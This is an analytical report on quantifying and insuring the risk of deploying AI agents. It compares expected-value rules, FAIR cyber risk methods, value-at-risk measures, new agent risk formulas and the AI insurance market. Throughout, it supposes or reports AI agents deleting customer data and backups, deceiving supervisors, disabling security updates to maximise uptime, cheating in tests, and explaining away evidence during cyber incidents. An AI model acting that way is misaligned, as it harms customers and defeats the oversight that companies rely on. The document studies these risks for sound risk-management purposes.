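Under the expected-value rule, a 1% chance of losing $50 million is equivalent to a certain loss of $500,000. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between the two, while a risk-averse person would pay more than $500,000 to avoid the gamble. Gordon and Loeb assume risk neutrality, which they consider reasonable for most security decisions but not for immense losses. They note that a risk-averse company would spend more on security.

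Economists usually represent risk aversion with a formula in which each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The operations company starts with $50 million. If it deploys the agent, it ends the year with $52.7 million in an ordinary year, or $2.7 million if a severe failure occurs. The rate of severe failures at which deploying stops being worthwhile depends heavily on how the company values its wealth, W.

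| Attitude to risk | Value of wealth W | Break-even severe failures a year | Decision at 0.01 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | W | 0.054 | Deploy |
| Mildly averse | √W | 0.034 | Deploy |
| More averse | ln W | 0.018 | Deploy |
| Strongly averse | −1/W | 0.003 | Don't deploy |

The facts about the agent are the same in every row, so better testing would not settle a disagreement between a risk-neutral board and a strongly risk-averse one. Investors with shares in a hundred companies can be nearly risk-neutral because one bankruptcy hardly affects them, but a founder with everything in the company can't. The results also depend on the $2.7 million that survives the failure. If nothing survived, the last two formulas would rule out deployment at any failure rate above zero, which suggests that averages handle ruin badly.

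A company that doesn't want to choose a formula can set a limit on its worst losses instead. Chatrath and colleagues' method allows for this, and one measure they suggest is conditional value at risk, the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. For the operations company, the average loss in the worst 1% of years is roughly $50 million. A board that set the limit at $20 million would reject the agent however much it earned.

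### Limited, justified and modifiable

*Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to the expected-value rule. The paper covers robots that keep learning after release and leaves systems based on language models to future work, but its argument is general enough to try on an office agent.

Van Lier and colleagues argue that perfect alignment is impossible because people disagree about which values a system should follow and who may choose them, values change over time, and nobody can encode them in full. Even a closely aligned system may do something unacceptable, so developers need to ask what would make the remaining misalignment acceptable. They compare this to building a playground, where the builder cannot stop children from falling but can make sure that they don't fall far or land on concrete. NIST's AI risk framework calls on organisations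 to document and monitor residual risk, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that it is acceptable, but neither fully defines what counts as acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues consider residual risk acceptable only if it is limited, justified and modifiable.

A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm. Van Lier and colleagues would consider how many people could suffer, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects would last and whether they could be reversed. Most of these factors can enter an expected-value calculation as part of the size of the loss. The two approaches differ mainly over probability. Under the expected-value rule, any finite harm becomes acceptable if it is unlikely enough, whereas van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability does not make catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable.

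This is a useful check on false precision about tiny probabilities, but they give no probability below which a deployer may ignore a disaster. Read literally, their condition would forbid deploying almost any agent with access to something important, since nobody can prove that a disaster is impossible.

Whether a risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation. Suppose the operations company rewrites its contracts so that customers bear $100,000 of the recoverable losses each year. Its expected loss falls to $700,000 and the case for deployment looks stronger, although the agent does as much harm as before. Counting everyone's losses would correct the total, but a $60,000 loss to the company would still count the same as a $60,000 loss to a customer who never agreed to the risk.

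A risk assessment is modifiable if the deployer can revise it as circumstances change. A one-off calculation leaves out the value of this flexibility, but an expected-value calculation over several years would include it, because being able to stop is worth money. So modifiability is good practice more than a separate principle. Van Lier and colleagues build it into a staged introduction, in which a robot works under supervision in an organisation before anyone can use it at home, and returns to an earlier stage if problems appear. For the operations company, this would work well for recoverable failures, which appear within months, but much less well for severe failures, which may not appear for decades.

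The three conditions cannot replace the expected-value rule, because they don't determine how much to spend or which of two acceptable agents to choose. Van Lier and colleagues want developers to reduce risk as far as reasonably possible, but judging what is reasonable requires comparing costs and benefits. The conditions work better as a test that a deployment must pass before anyone compares its value with that of the alternatives.

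The operations agent would fail this test. It could cause more harm than the company's $50 million would cover, and the customers who would bear most of that harm have not accepted the risk. The narrower agent would probably pass if its access restrictions hold, and choosing it would cost the company $40,000 a year.

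## How does cyber risk quantification price agent failures?

The operations company's expected loss of $800,000 a year is calculated from four numbers: two failure rates and two costs. The total doesn't show how uncertain these numbers are, or that the company would lose about $300,000 in a typical year and everything it owns in a rare one. Cyber risk quantification is a family of methods for estimating, in money, the full range of losses an organisation might face. Analysts developed the best-known method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), for threats such as hacking and data theft, and now apply it to AI agents.

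### From a scenario to a cost

FAIR consists of two standards from The Open Group, an industry consortium. The *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss, and the *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* explains how to estimate both.

An analyst starts by describing one kind of loss event, including what the organisation could lose and who or what could cause it. For the operations company, one scenario is that the agent destroys hundreds of customers' data and the backups. Outages need a separate analysis because their frequency and cost are so different.

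The analyst then estimates how often the event will happen. A company with records of similar losses can use those directly, as it might for the five recoverable failures a year. Otherwise, the analyst can split the frequency into two parts:

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

A threat event is an attempt or accident that could cause a loss, and susceptibility is the probability that it does. Suppose the operations agent tries to delete customers' data and backups once in a million tasks, or 0.1 times a year, and the safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. The susceptibility is 10%, so the loss event frequency is 0.01 a year.

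The last estimate is the cost of each event. Primary losses, such as repairs and lost work, follow directly from the event. Secondary losses, such as lawsuits, fines and lost customers, come from other people's reactions and don't always occur. For example, a recoverable failure might cost the company $40,000 in repairs, with a 40% chance that customers then claim another $50,000. The average cost is $40,000 + 40% × $50,000, or $60,000.

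FAIR counts only losses to the organisation itself, so a severe failure enters the analysis as $50 million, not $350 million.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Analysts rarely know these values exactly, so they give each one a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. The Open Group advises them to start with absurdly wide limits, narrow them, and test the result with an imaginary bet. The analyst can either win $1,000 if the true value falls within the range, or spin a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times in ten. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range. Analysts are well calibrated if about 90% of their 90% ranges contain the true value.

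Breaking a hard question into easier ones also helps. Someone who doesn't know how many plays Shakespeare wrote might guess that he worked for 10 to 30 years and wrote one to three plays a year, which gives a range of 10 to 90 plays.

Analysts combine the ranges with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws random values from the ranges, calculates how many failures happen in one simulated year and what they cost, and repeats this thousands of times. At the operations company's estimated rates, about 100 of 10,000 simulated years would contain a severe failure. A simulation of only 100 years would have a 37% chance of containing none, which would make the agent look far safer than it is.

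### What the loss exceedance curve shows

A loss exceedance curve gives the probability that a year's losses will exceed each amount. An organisation can compare it with a tolerance curve, which gives the highest probability it will accept for each amount. If we assume that every failure costs its average amount, we can calculate the operations company's figures without a simulation. Suppose its board has chosen the limits in the last column.

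| Losses in a year above | Probability with the operations agent | Highest probability the board accepts |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 39% | 50% |
| $500,000 | 7.7% | 10% |
| $1 million | 1.0% | 2% |
| $10 million | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The agent is within the first three limits but exceeds the last by a factor of ten. The probability hardly changes between $1 million and $10 million because almost every year with losses above $1 million includes a severe failure.

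Many organisations reduce the curve to a single number, often value at risk. The 99% value at risk is the amount that losses will exceed in no more than 1% of years. The FAIR Institute, which promotes the FAIR method, calls it the only international standard value-at-risk model for cybersecurity and operational risk.

Value at risk works badly for the operations agent. If severe failures happen independently at an average rate of 0.01 a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 0.995%. Because this is just under 1%, the 99th-percentile loss doesn't include a severe failure. The value at risk is $960,000, the cost of 16 recoverable failures. A board that set a limit of $1 million at that percentile would approve an agent that could bankrupt the company.

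Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases, does reflect the severe failure. A severe failure occurs in about 99.5% of the worst 1% of years, so the average loss in those years is about $49.8 million.

| Measure of annual loss | Operations agent | Narrower agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $800,000 | $240,000 |
| Value at risk, 99% | $960,000 | $540,000 |
| Conditional value at risk, 99% | $49.8 million | $614,000 |

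The operations agent is less than twice as risky as the narrower one when measured by value at risk, but about 80 times as risky by conditional value at risk.

Value at risk can also change abruptly. If the rate of severe failures were 1.01 in 10 million tasks instead of 1, the chance of a severe failure in a year would rise just above 1%, and the value at risk would jump from $960,000 to $50 million. Conditional value at risk changes more smoothly. Halving the rate of severe failures would reduce it to about $25 million.

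Even conditional value at risk can make a disaster look small if it is rare enough. A $50 million loss once in 100,000 years adds only about $50,000 to the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

These figures are calculated as if the rate of severe failures were known. Suppose the analyst instead gives a 90% range of 0.001 to 0.1 failures a year, with a lognormal distribution (one with a long upper tail) and a median of 0.01. The high rates raise the average more than the low rates reduce it, so the chance of a severe failure in a year rises to about 2.5%. The expected loss from severe failures rises from $500,000 to about $1.2 million, and the value at risk becomes $50 million.

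Accounting for the uncertainty lowers the operations agent's net value from $2.2 million to about $1.5 million a year, below the narrower agent's $2.16 million. The narrower agent is now the better choice, even though the analyst's central estimate hasn't changed.

### How safeguards enter the calculation

The FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM) extends FAIR to estimate how much safeguards reduce risk. The FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* sorts the functions of safeguards into three groups. Loss event functions prevent, detect or respond to losses. Variance management functions, such as audits and software updates, keep other safeguards working as intended. Decision support functions, such as training and risk analysis, help people make decisions that fit the organisation's goals.

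Any one preventive safeguard can stop a loss, so if two independent ones each stop 90% of attempts, only 1% get through. Detection requires every step to work. The company has to record the agent's activity, and someone has to check the record and recognise that something is wrong. If each of these three steps works 90% of the time, the company detects only 73% of failures. Both calculations assume independence, but two AI monitors built on the same model may miss the same things.

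Safeguards also degrade. The FAIR Institute's *5 Key Insights from FAIR-CAM on Analyzing Effectiveness of Cybersecurity Controls* explains that analysts should combine how well a safeguard works in its intended state with how well it works when degraded, for example when anti-malware software is out of date.

Suppose the operations company's safeguards stop 90% of destructive actions when properly configured but only 50% when misconfigured, and they are misconfigured for 10% of the year. On average, they stop 86%, so the rate of severe failures rises from 0.01 to 0.014 a year and the expected annual loss from them rises by $200,000. This increase makes the narrower agent the better choice. The company could also rationally spend up to $200,000 a year on keeping the safeguards properly configured.

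The FAIR Institute acknowledges that data on how well safeguards work can be scarce. For some functions, it expects calibrated expert estimates and benchmarks to be the best or only evidence available.

### When the threat is the company's own agent

FAIR estimates susceptibility by comparing a threat's capability with the strength of the safeguards. This makes sense for a burglar or a hacker, whom stronger safeguards may keep out, but a company's own agent already has valid credentials. If it has permission to delete backups, it doesn't have to overcome any safeguard to delete them, so susceptibility is close to 100%.

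The operations company has safeguards that stop nine in ten destructive actions. Without these safeguards, severe failures would occur at a rate of 0.1 a year and their expected loss would be about $5 million, more than the $3 million the agent yields. The case for deploying this agent therefore depends on restrictions that apply even to authorised users, such as a second approval for deletions.

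The Open Group recommends labelling a risk "unstable" if losses are rare only because threat events are rare, and no safeguard would stop the ones that occur. Its example is a rogue database administrator. An unrestricted agent poses a similar risk, since the company's safety depends entirely on how rarely the agent attempts something harmful. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists both AI agents and privileged insiders as possible threats.

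The comparison with an employee does not extend to motives. Analysts using FAIR estimate how likely a threat is to act based on the expected gain, the effort required and the risk of punishment. An employee may leave the database alone for fear of prison, but an agent has no salary or liberty to lose. The Open Group notes that deterrents may not work on non-human threats. It also describes artificially intelligent threats, such as malicious programs, as extensions of their human creators. That description does not fit a misaligned agent that acts against its creators' wishes.

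An agent may handle thousands of tasks in the same way and make the same mistake in all of them. This is another problem for FAIR because The Open Group assumes that the framework's risk factors are independent and identically distributed, so one failure does not make another more likely.

Suppose the operations company's recoverable failures come in batches of ten, because the agent misreads an update notice and takes ten customers offline before anyone stops it. If this happens once every two years on average, the company still averages five failures a year, with an expected loss of $800,000. An analyst who counted only the average number of failures would see no change, but the chance of losing more than $1 million in a year rises from 1.0% to 9.9%, above the board's limit of 2%.

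A model update can also change the failure rate. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than Claude Opus 5, but a future update could make an agent worse. If an update tripled the operations agent's rate of severe failures to 0.03 a year, the agent would be worth no more than human staff. The company's existing records would not show the increase, because they would describe the model before the update.

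FAIR-CAM's variance management functions include change control and testing before release. For an agent, this could mean keeping the old version until the new one has passed the company's own tests. Wan argues in *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM* that these functions suit AI agents well, but concedes that there is no firm rule for when an agent's decision counts as a variance. A person's disagreement with the decision is not enough. Without a clearer rule, a company will struggle to count bad judgements, though it can still count outages and unauthorised deletions.

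FAIR also leaves out undetected losses. The Open Group treats an undiscovered breach as a threat event and counts it as a loss only after the organisation detects it. A company that rarely checks what its agent does will therefore record fewer losses, and its analysts may conclude that the agent is safe.

### New formulas for agents

Two papers from 2026 propose formulas designed for agents. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, trace how a failure spreads through a system, for example from corrupted data to a bad decision to a harmful action. They then score the whole path with a formula called FRIESA-K:

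risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) ÷ K

Reachability is how exposed the path is, and exploitability is how easily someone could use it. Severity is the harm at the end of the path, and amplification is how much the failure spreads on the way. K, the effectiveness of the safeguards, is the probability of catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them.

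K is the most useful part of the formula because analysts must calculate the effect of safeguards from a model of how the system moves between states such as compromised, contained and recovered, rather than simply rate a safeguard as "strong".

Karim and colleagues simulated two cases, each 5,000 times.

| Simulated case | K | Probability of catastrophe with safeguards | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
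| Warehouse robot | 1.527 | 50.6% | 2,563,283 |
| Bank agent processing loan documents | 1.339 | 22.3% | 966,412 |

In the bank's case, the safeguards reduce the probability of catastrophe from about 30% to 22.3%. These probabilities cover only the 0.75 seconds after the researchers introduce a failure, so a bank can't use them to estimate how often a catastrophe would occur in a year.

Karim and colleagues intend their risk scores only for comparison. The scores look like dollar amounts but are not calibrated to money or physical harm. The comparison also depends heavily on assumptions. The robot's score is 2.65 times the bank agent's because the product of its assigned severity and amplification values is 2.64 times as large and the other inputs almost cancel out. Karim and colleagues also assume that an adversary causes the failure, so a company would have to adapt the formula for an agent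 that fails on its own.

*Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) focuses on an agent's beliefs about its situation. A language model assigns probabilities to several possible states of the world, and a statistical filter combines them with earlier estimates. Dixon's measure, Belief-at-Risk, multiplies the uncertainty of the resulting beliefs by one plus a measure of how much they have just changed, and by the conditional value at risk at the 95% level.

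Dixon tested this on share prices from 2021 to 2025. The model estimated which of four conditions, from optimism to crisis, the stock market was in, and the estimates determined how much to invest in a fund that tracks US shares. The average Belief-at-Risk score was 0.00602 and the highest was 0.0338. These scores are based on investment losses, so they are not calibrated to the cost or frequency of agents acting against instructions.

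The formula also has a serious weakness for misalignment. An agent that is completely certain has a Belief-at-Risk of zero, even if it is wrong. With two possible states and no recent change in beliefs, an agent that is 99% sure of one state scores about 8% as high as an agent that is evenly divided. Dixon recognises that a confident but mistaken agent can be dangerous, but the formula does not reflect this. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, so a measure that rewards confidence could have rated them as safe.

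Dixon estimates residual risk by multiplying the original risk by one minus the effectiveness of the safeguards. In a hypothetical example, human approval reduces unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, so its effectiveness is 80%. Counting incidents this way ignores how much each one costs. If the operations company's safeguards prevented every recoverable failure but no severe ones, they would be 99.8% effective by this measure, yet $500,000 of the $800,000 expected loss would remain.

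### Are the inputs just guesses?

Critics of FAIR argue that its results can be no better than its inputs, which are often guesswork. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article from 2018 or earlier, describes FAIR as the most common method among banks for quantifying cyber threats. It also quotes Rohan Amin, then JP Morgan's chief information security officer, who called estimates of the loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess".

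Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cyber Risk* that actuaries often have to rely on expert judgement because reliable data remain so scarce. A few extreme losses can also dominate the data that exist. In a survey of the French market, insurers' cyber claims came to 167% of premiums. Excluding four of the 182 claims would have reduced that to 85%.

In the worst case, extreme losses are common enough that the theoretical average is infinite, and adding more data will not produce a stable estimate. The operations company avoids this problem for its own loss, which can't exceed $50 million, but the $350 million estimate of total harm may be far too low.

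The objection that there is too little data is even stronger for agents, because they have a shorter history than ordinary cyberattacks. The Open Group accepts that FAIR cannot supply missing data on rare events, but replies that every other method has the same problem. An analyst who rates a risk "amber" is also guessing how large it is, but doesn't give a figure.

The Open Group's example of a colour scale rates an average annual loss of $100,000 to $999,999 as moderate. The operations agent, the narrower agent and human staff would all get that label, which hides the fact that only the operations agent could bankrupt the company through a severe failure. Labels also can't be multiplied meaningfully, since a severity of 5 isn't necessarily five times as bad as a severity of 1.

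Stating the numbers also lets other people find mistakes in them. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* analyses an agent that scans 500 suppliers a day for security problems and emails them its findings. The analysis assumes that 0.5% of scans lead to a harmful email and that each such email costs $50,000 to $250,000 in legal fees and settlements. It concludes that the company would lose $6 million to $12 million a year.

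The analysis puts the number of harmful emails at 2.5 a week, but 0.5% of 500 is 2.5 a day. Over 260 working days, that comes to 650 emails and a loss of $32.5 million to $162.5 million. This loss is implausibly high, which suggests that most harmful emails would not lead to a legal dispute and that the assumed cost is wrong too.

The FAIR Institute also estimates that having a person approve each email would reduce the loss to less than $50,000 a year. For that estimate to hold at the assumed costs, the reviewer would have to miss fewer than one in 650 harmful emails. A reviewer who missed 1% would let through six or seven a year, costing at least $325,000. A chart that marked the agent red before review and green afterwards would not show these problems.

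As the break-even rates showed, a guess matters only if it could change the decision. When analysts disagree, The Open Group suggests running the analysis with both figures. If one analyst puts the operations agent's rate of severe failures at 0.005 a year and another puts it at 0.02, the agent's net value is $2.45 million under the first estimate and $1.7 million under the second. Both values are higher than the net value of human staff, so the disagreement affects only the choice between the two agents.

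These replies show that explicit estimates are better than hidden ones, but they don't show that explicit estimates are accurate. The Open Group describes calibration as a skill that analysts can learn, but its standard gives no data on the accuracy of trained analysts' cyber loss predictions. A company can test its own analysts by comparing their past ranges with what happened. If an analyst was 90% confident in each of 20 ranges but only 14 contained the true value, the analyst is probably overconfident, because a perfectly calibrated analyst would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

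The operations company could test its estimate of recoverable failures within a year. If the true average is five a year, the company should see two to nine failures in about 93% of years, so 14 in the first year would be strong evidence that the estimate is too low. But an analyst who predicts outages well may still be badly wrong about severe failures.

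## Which agent losses will insurers carry?

By late 2026, some insurers would cover losses from AI agents up to about $50 million, but they were trying to avoid covering flaws that could affect thousands of customers at once. A company that underestimates how often its agent fails may not find out for decades, but it can use an insurance quote as a second opinion, because the insurer has to pay the claims if it makes the same mistake.

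### How an underwriter decides

Underwriters decide which risks an insurer accepts and on what terms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions that make a risk easier to insure. The insurer needs many similar customers whose losses are independent. The losses should be accidental, with a definite time, place, amount and cause. The insurer must be able to calculate the chance of loss, and customers must be able to afford the premium. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the largest possible loss should be bounded.

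The operations company's recoverable failures meet most of these conditions, because they happen about five times a year and cost about $60,000 each. Its severe failures don't meet most of them, because nobody can calculate their rate with confidence and each causes $350 million of harm.

Misalignment also makes it harder to say what counts as an accident. Insurers generally don't pay for harm that a customer causes on purpose. When an agent causes harm by deceiving its supervisors, the company did not intend that harm, but Trout and colleagues point out that traditional policies don't settle how to treat such a case.

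If the risk is insurable, the underwriter calculates a premium. Trout and colleagues multiply the severity of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses the agent. They adjust the result for the system's design, the customer's industry and accumulation (many insured losses from one cause), then divide by one minus the profit margin.

Suppose the operations company wants a policy that pays up to $50 million a year, with a deductible of $50,000, the part of each loss that the company pays itself. The insurer would pay $10,000 towards each recoverable failure, or $50,000 a year. Severe failures, at the company's own estimate of 0.01 a year, would cost the insurer another $500,000 a year on average. If expenses and profit take 35% of the premium, the premium is $550,000 ÷ 0.65, or about $850,000.

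A careful insurer would also charge for uncertainty. If the rate of severe failures could be between 0.001 and 0.1 a year, as in the earlier simulation, the expected cost of those failures rises to about $1.2 million.

| Agent | Expected claims a year | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Operations agent, company's estimate | $550,000 | $850,000 |
| Operations agent, uncertain failure rate | $1.25 million | $1.9 million |
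| Narrower agent | $40,000 | $60,000 |

The insurer would charge about 30 times as much for the operations agent as for the narrower one, although their net values differed by only $40,000 a year in the company's first calculation.

The underwriter can also exclude some losses or require safeguards. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that an agent's permissions, such as the authority to move money or change live systems, matter more to the price of insuring it than the customer's revenue does. An underwriter could require the "rule of two", which Trout and colleagues give as an example of good practice. Under this rule, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. This makes it much harder for an attacker to steal data by planting instructions in an email, but it would not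 stop a misaligned agent that reads only trusted input from deleting backups.

### Pricing without a claims history

Cyber insurers started selling policies before they had much claims data. According to Zhu, they relied on loss scenarios, assessments of what each customer could lose, catastrophe models and support from reinsurers, which insure insurers. In a common arrangement called quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of premiums and claims, so an insurer that has misjudged the risk bears only part of the losses.

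Zhu proposes a similar method for agents. The underwriter lists what the agent can do and checks how well the safeguards work, then builds a set of loss scenarios. The underwriter estimates the cost of each scenario from similar claims in other kinds of insurance. For example, a day-long outage costs a customer about the same whether an agent or a technician caused it. Finally, the underwriter maps which customers depend on the same models and cloud providers.

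This approach got cyber insurance started, but the market remained unstable. Premiums jumped after ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021, and insurers still pass about half of all cyber premiums to reinsurers. Trout and colleagues report that businesses with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach.

Agent risks will be harder to price because the models change quickly. By the time an insurer has settled last year's claims, its customers may be using different models. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test each customer's system, using realistic tasks to estimate how often it fails and deliberate attacks to find out how bad a failure could be.

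An insurer can use such tests to judge which of two systems is safer, but they can't simply replace claims data, because a single model's failure rate can vary widely between exercises, as the results for Claude Mythos 5 showed.

Records of an agent's actions may be more useful. Xu (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, used 1,000 such records from coding agents to choose safeguards, and those safeguards reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. An insurer would still need to know whether the result holds for agents that handle customers or money.

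### What companies can buy in late 2026

Most insurance for agents is "silent", meaning it comes from older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was silent. Insurers had mostly not charged for this coverage, and customers could not be sure it would pay out.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live databases of a company called PocketOS. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses this case to show how unclear it can be which policy covers such a loss. Several kinds of policy might apply, and each has gaps.

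| Policy | What it usually covers | Difficulty with a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Losses from a security breach or similar event | The agent may have had permission to use the system |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses from faulty technology or services | Some insurers now exclude errors by AI |
| Commercial general liability | Injury and property damage | Poor fit for purely financial losses |
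| Directors and officers | Claims about how leaders ran the company | Some insurers exclude any use of AI |
| Specialist AI liability | Harm from AI errors, even without a breach | Low limits and little claims experience |

Insurers are now ending silent cover, often by excluding AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. As the law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, US state regulators approved more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies.

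The standard exclusion would make little difference to the operations company, whose outages cause mainly financial losses. The "absolute" exclusions that a few insurers have introduced are a bigger problem. W. R. Berkley's applies to errors and omissions policies as well as directors and officers policies, so it could remove the cover that a technology company is most likely to need. Fenwick warns that a company can also lose cover through small changes to definitions, which it may notice only when it makes a claim.

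Exclusions are spreading faster than new cover, according to Erin Kenneally, who was interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Her company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, so it stands to gain from the concern.

Cyber insurers have been more willing to keep covering AI. In August 2026, the trade publication Carrier Management reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies after AI developers disclosed that agents had broken into outside companies. The difficult cases have no attacker. For example, a company might give an agent network access to fix security weaknesses, and the agent might exploit one and expose private data.

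QBE says its cyber policies still cover losses if an AI failure leads to a conventional cyber incident. Most insurers are clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions, but some are discussing exclusions for events that affect many organisations at once. Some may also decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. Losses caused by the agent that turned off security updates to maximise uptime could then go uncovered, because nobody had broken in and the software was working.

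Even insurers that describe AI losses in detail may not say who will pay for them. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) discusses a September 2026 report in which the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM set out four scenarios, including an outage at an AI provider and a faulty output that harms a third party. Each scenario involves different policies, but the report does not specify which.

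A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by buying a specialist AI policy. PYMNTS reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Leung and colleagues list a $25 million policy from Armilla and a $50 million policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which ties its cover to an audit.

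Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI threats. Of the positions insurers had visibly taken, 52.7% were claims to offer cover. But the researchers relied on public materials, including advertising, and warn that the contracts themselves probably provide less cover.

### When one flaw hits every customer

Insurance works because most customers don't have a loss in the same year. If they all use the same AI model, most of them may have a loss at once.

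Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of an agent failure that costs the insurer $10 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, and the chance of more than 20 is about 0.15%. Now suppose the failures all come from one flaw in a shared model. The flaw has a 1% chance of appearing in any year and affects every firm when it does.

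| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's chance of a loss | 1% a year | 1% a year |
| Insurer's expected claims | $100 million a year | $100 million a year |
| Typical year | About ten claims | No claims |
| Claims in a one-in-200 year | $190 million | $10 billion |

Regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital for a one-in-200-year loss. With a shared flaw, this insurer would need more than 50 times as much money available as it would without one, although its expected claims are the same. Insuring more firms that use the same model would make the problem worse. Like value at risk, the one-in-200 test would miss a rarer flaw, such as one with a 0.4% chance of appearing each year, which could still bankrupt the insurer.

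Real failures fall between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80% of deployments. They add that each provider offers several models with different weaknesses, and that most companies that build applications keep a second provider as a backup. A backup helps when a model stops working, but it does little good when the model keeps working and does something harmful, because nobody knows to switch.

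Insurers currently control accumulation with low coverage limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, at least for now. Misalignment comes from the model, so every firm using the same version is likely to share it to some extent. A policy with this exclusion might cover losses from a badly configured agent but not from a misaligned one, which would leave a large gap for deployers worried about misalignment.

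The exclusion would also be hard to apply. After a failure, the insurer would have to show that the model caused it, not the customer's instructions or software. Trout and colleagues say this is often impossible without detailed logs, so a company that buys such a policy may end up in a dispute with its insurer over the cause of a loss.

### A plan for larger policies

Trout and colleagues believe insurers could offer cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they cooperate. They propose an "insurance stack" of eight interdependent parts: incident data, research on accumulation, technical standards, contract wording, customer selection, pricing, monitoring and claims handling. For instance, a standard that requires detailed logs makes it easier to enforce an exclusion, and the resulting claims data improve the next year's pricing.

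Insurers have worked to reduce the risks they cover before. In 1894, insurers worried about electrical fires helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which tested equipment and set safety standards. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists set up a study of claims to find safer practices. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better equipment and training may explain part of the improvement.

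Trout and colleagues treat catastrophic risks separately in their plan. They think private insurers could offer almost no cover for losses above about $50 billion, such as those from an AI-enabled biological attack or a loss of control. For these losses, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose their money if a catastrophe happens, special liability laws and government support. Their model is American nuclear insurance, in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. No comparable arrangement exists for AI, so a deployer can't transfer these risks by buying insurance.

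They also describe a disaster that does about $100 billion in direct damage but costs the US economy several trillion dollars, as insurers withdraw and companies stop adopting AI. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that this is a scenario, not a forecast. It includes no estimate of how likely such a disaster is.

Some of the report's authors have a commercial interest in its conclusions. The lead author and several others work for AIUC, which sells standards, audits and insurance for agents, as Goldman (2025) describes in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* Others work for insurers, brokers and AI developers. The report discloses AIUC's conflict of interest where it compares safety standards, one of which is AIUC's own. Fenwick and Leung and colleagues independently confirm that exclusions are spreading. The 90% estimate and the claim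 that companies need specialist policies warrant more caution, since both help AIUC's business.

### Does insurance make companies careless?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay for the consequences. In the earlier example, the operations company's best choice was to spend $200,000 on new safeguards. Suppose a policy paid for all losses above a $50,000 deductible on each failure, with no upper limit. The company's own expected loss before any new safeguards would fall from $800,000 to about $250,000. If its premium did not depend on its safeguards, its best choice under the same formula would be to spend only about $24,000 on them.

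Insurers can require safeguards or charge less to companies that have them. Some cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. AIUC ties its policy to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which it revises every quarter.

The evidence from cyber insurance is mixed. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which losses to insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. They also found that the gap between the best and worst cyber insurers' claims, as a share of premiums, grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. This suggests good underwriting matters, but insurers can get both results by choosing customers who were already careful, which doesn't make anyone safer.

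Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurance reduces harm. One reason is that criminals may attack more often if they expect insurers to pay ransoms. This could apply to hijacked agents, but not to misaligned ones, which don't collect ransoms.

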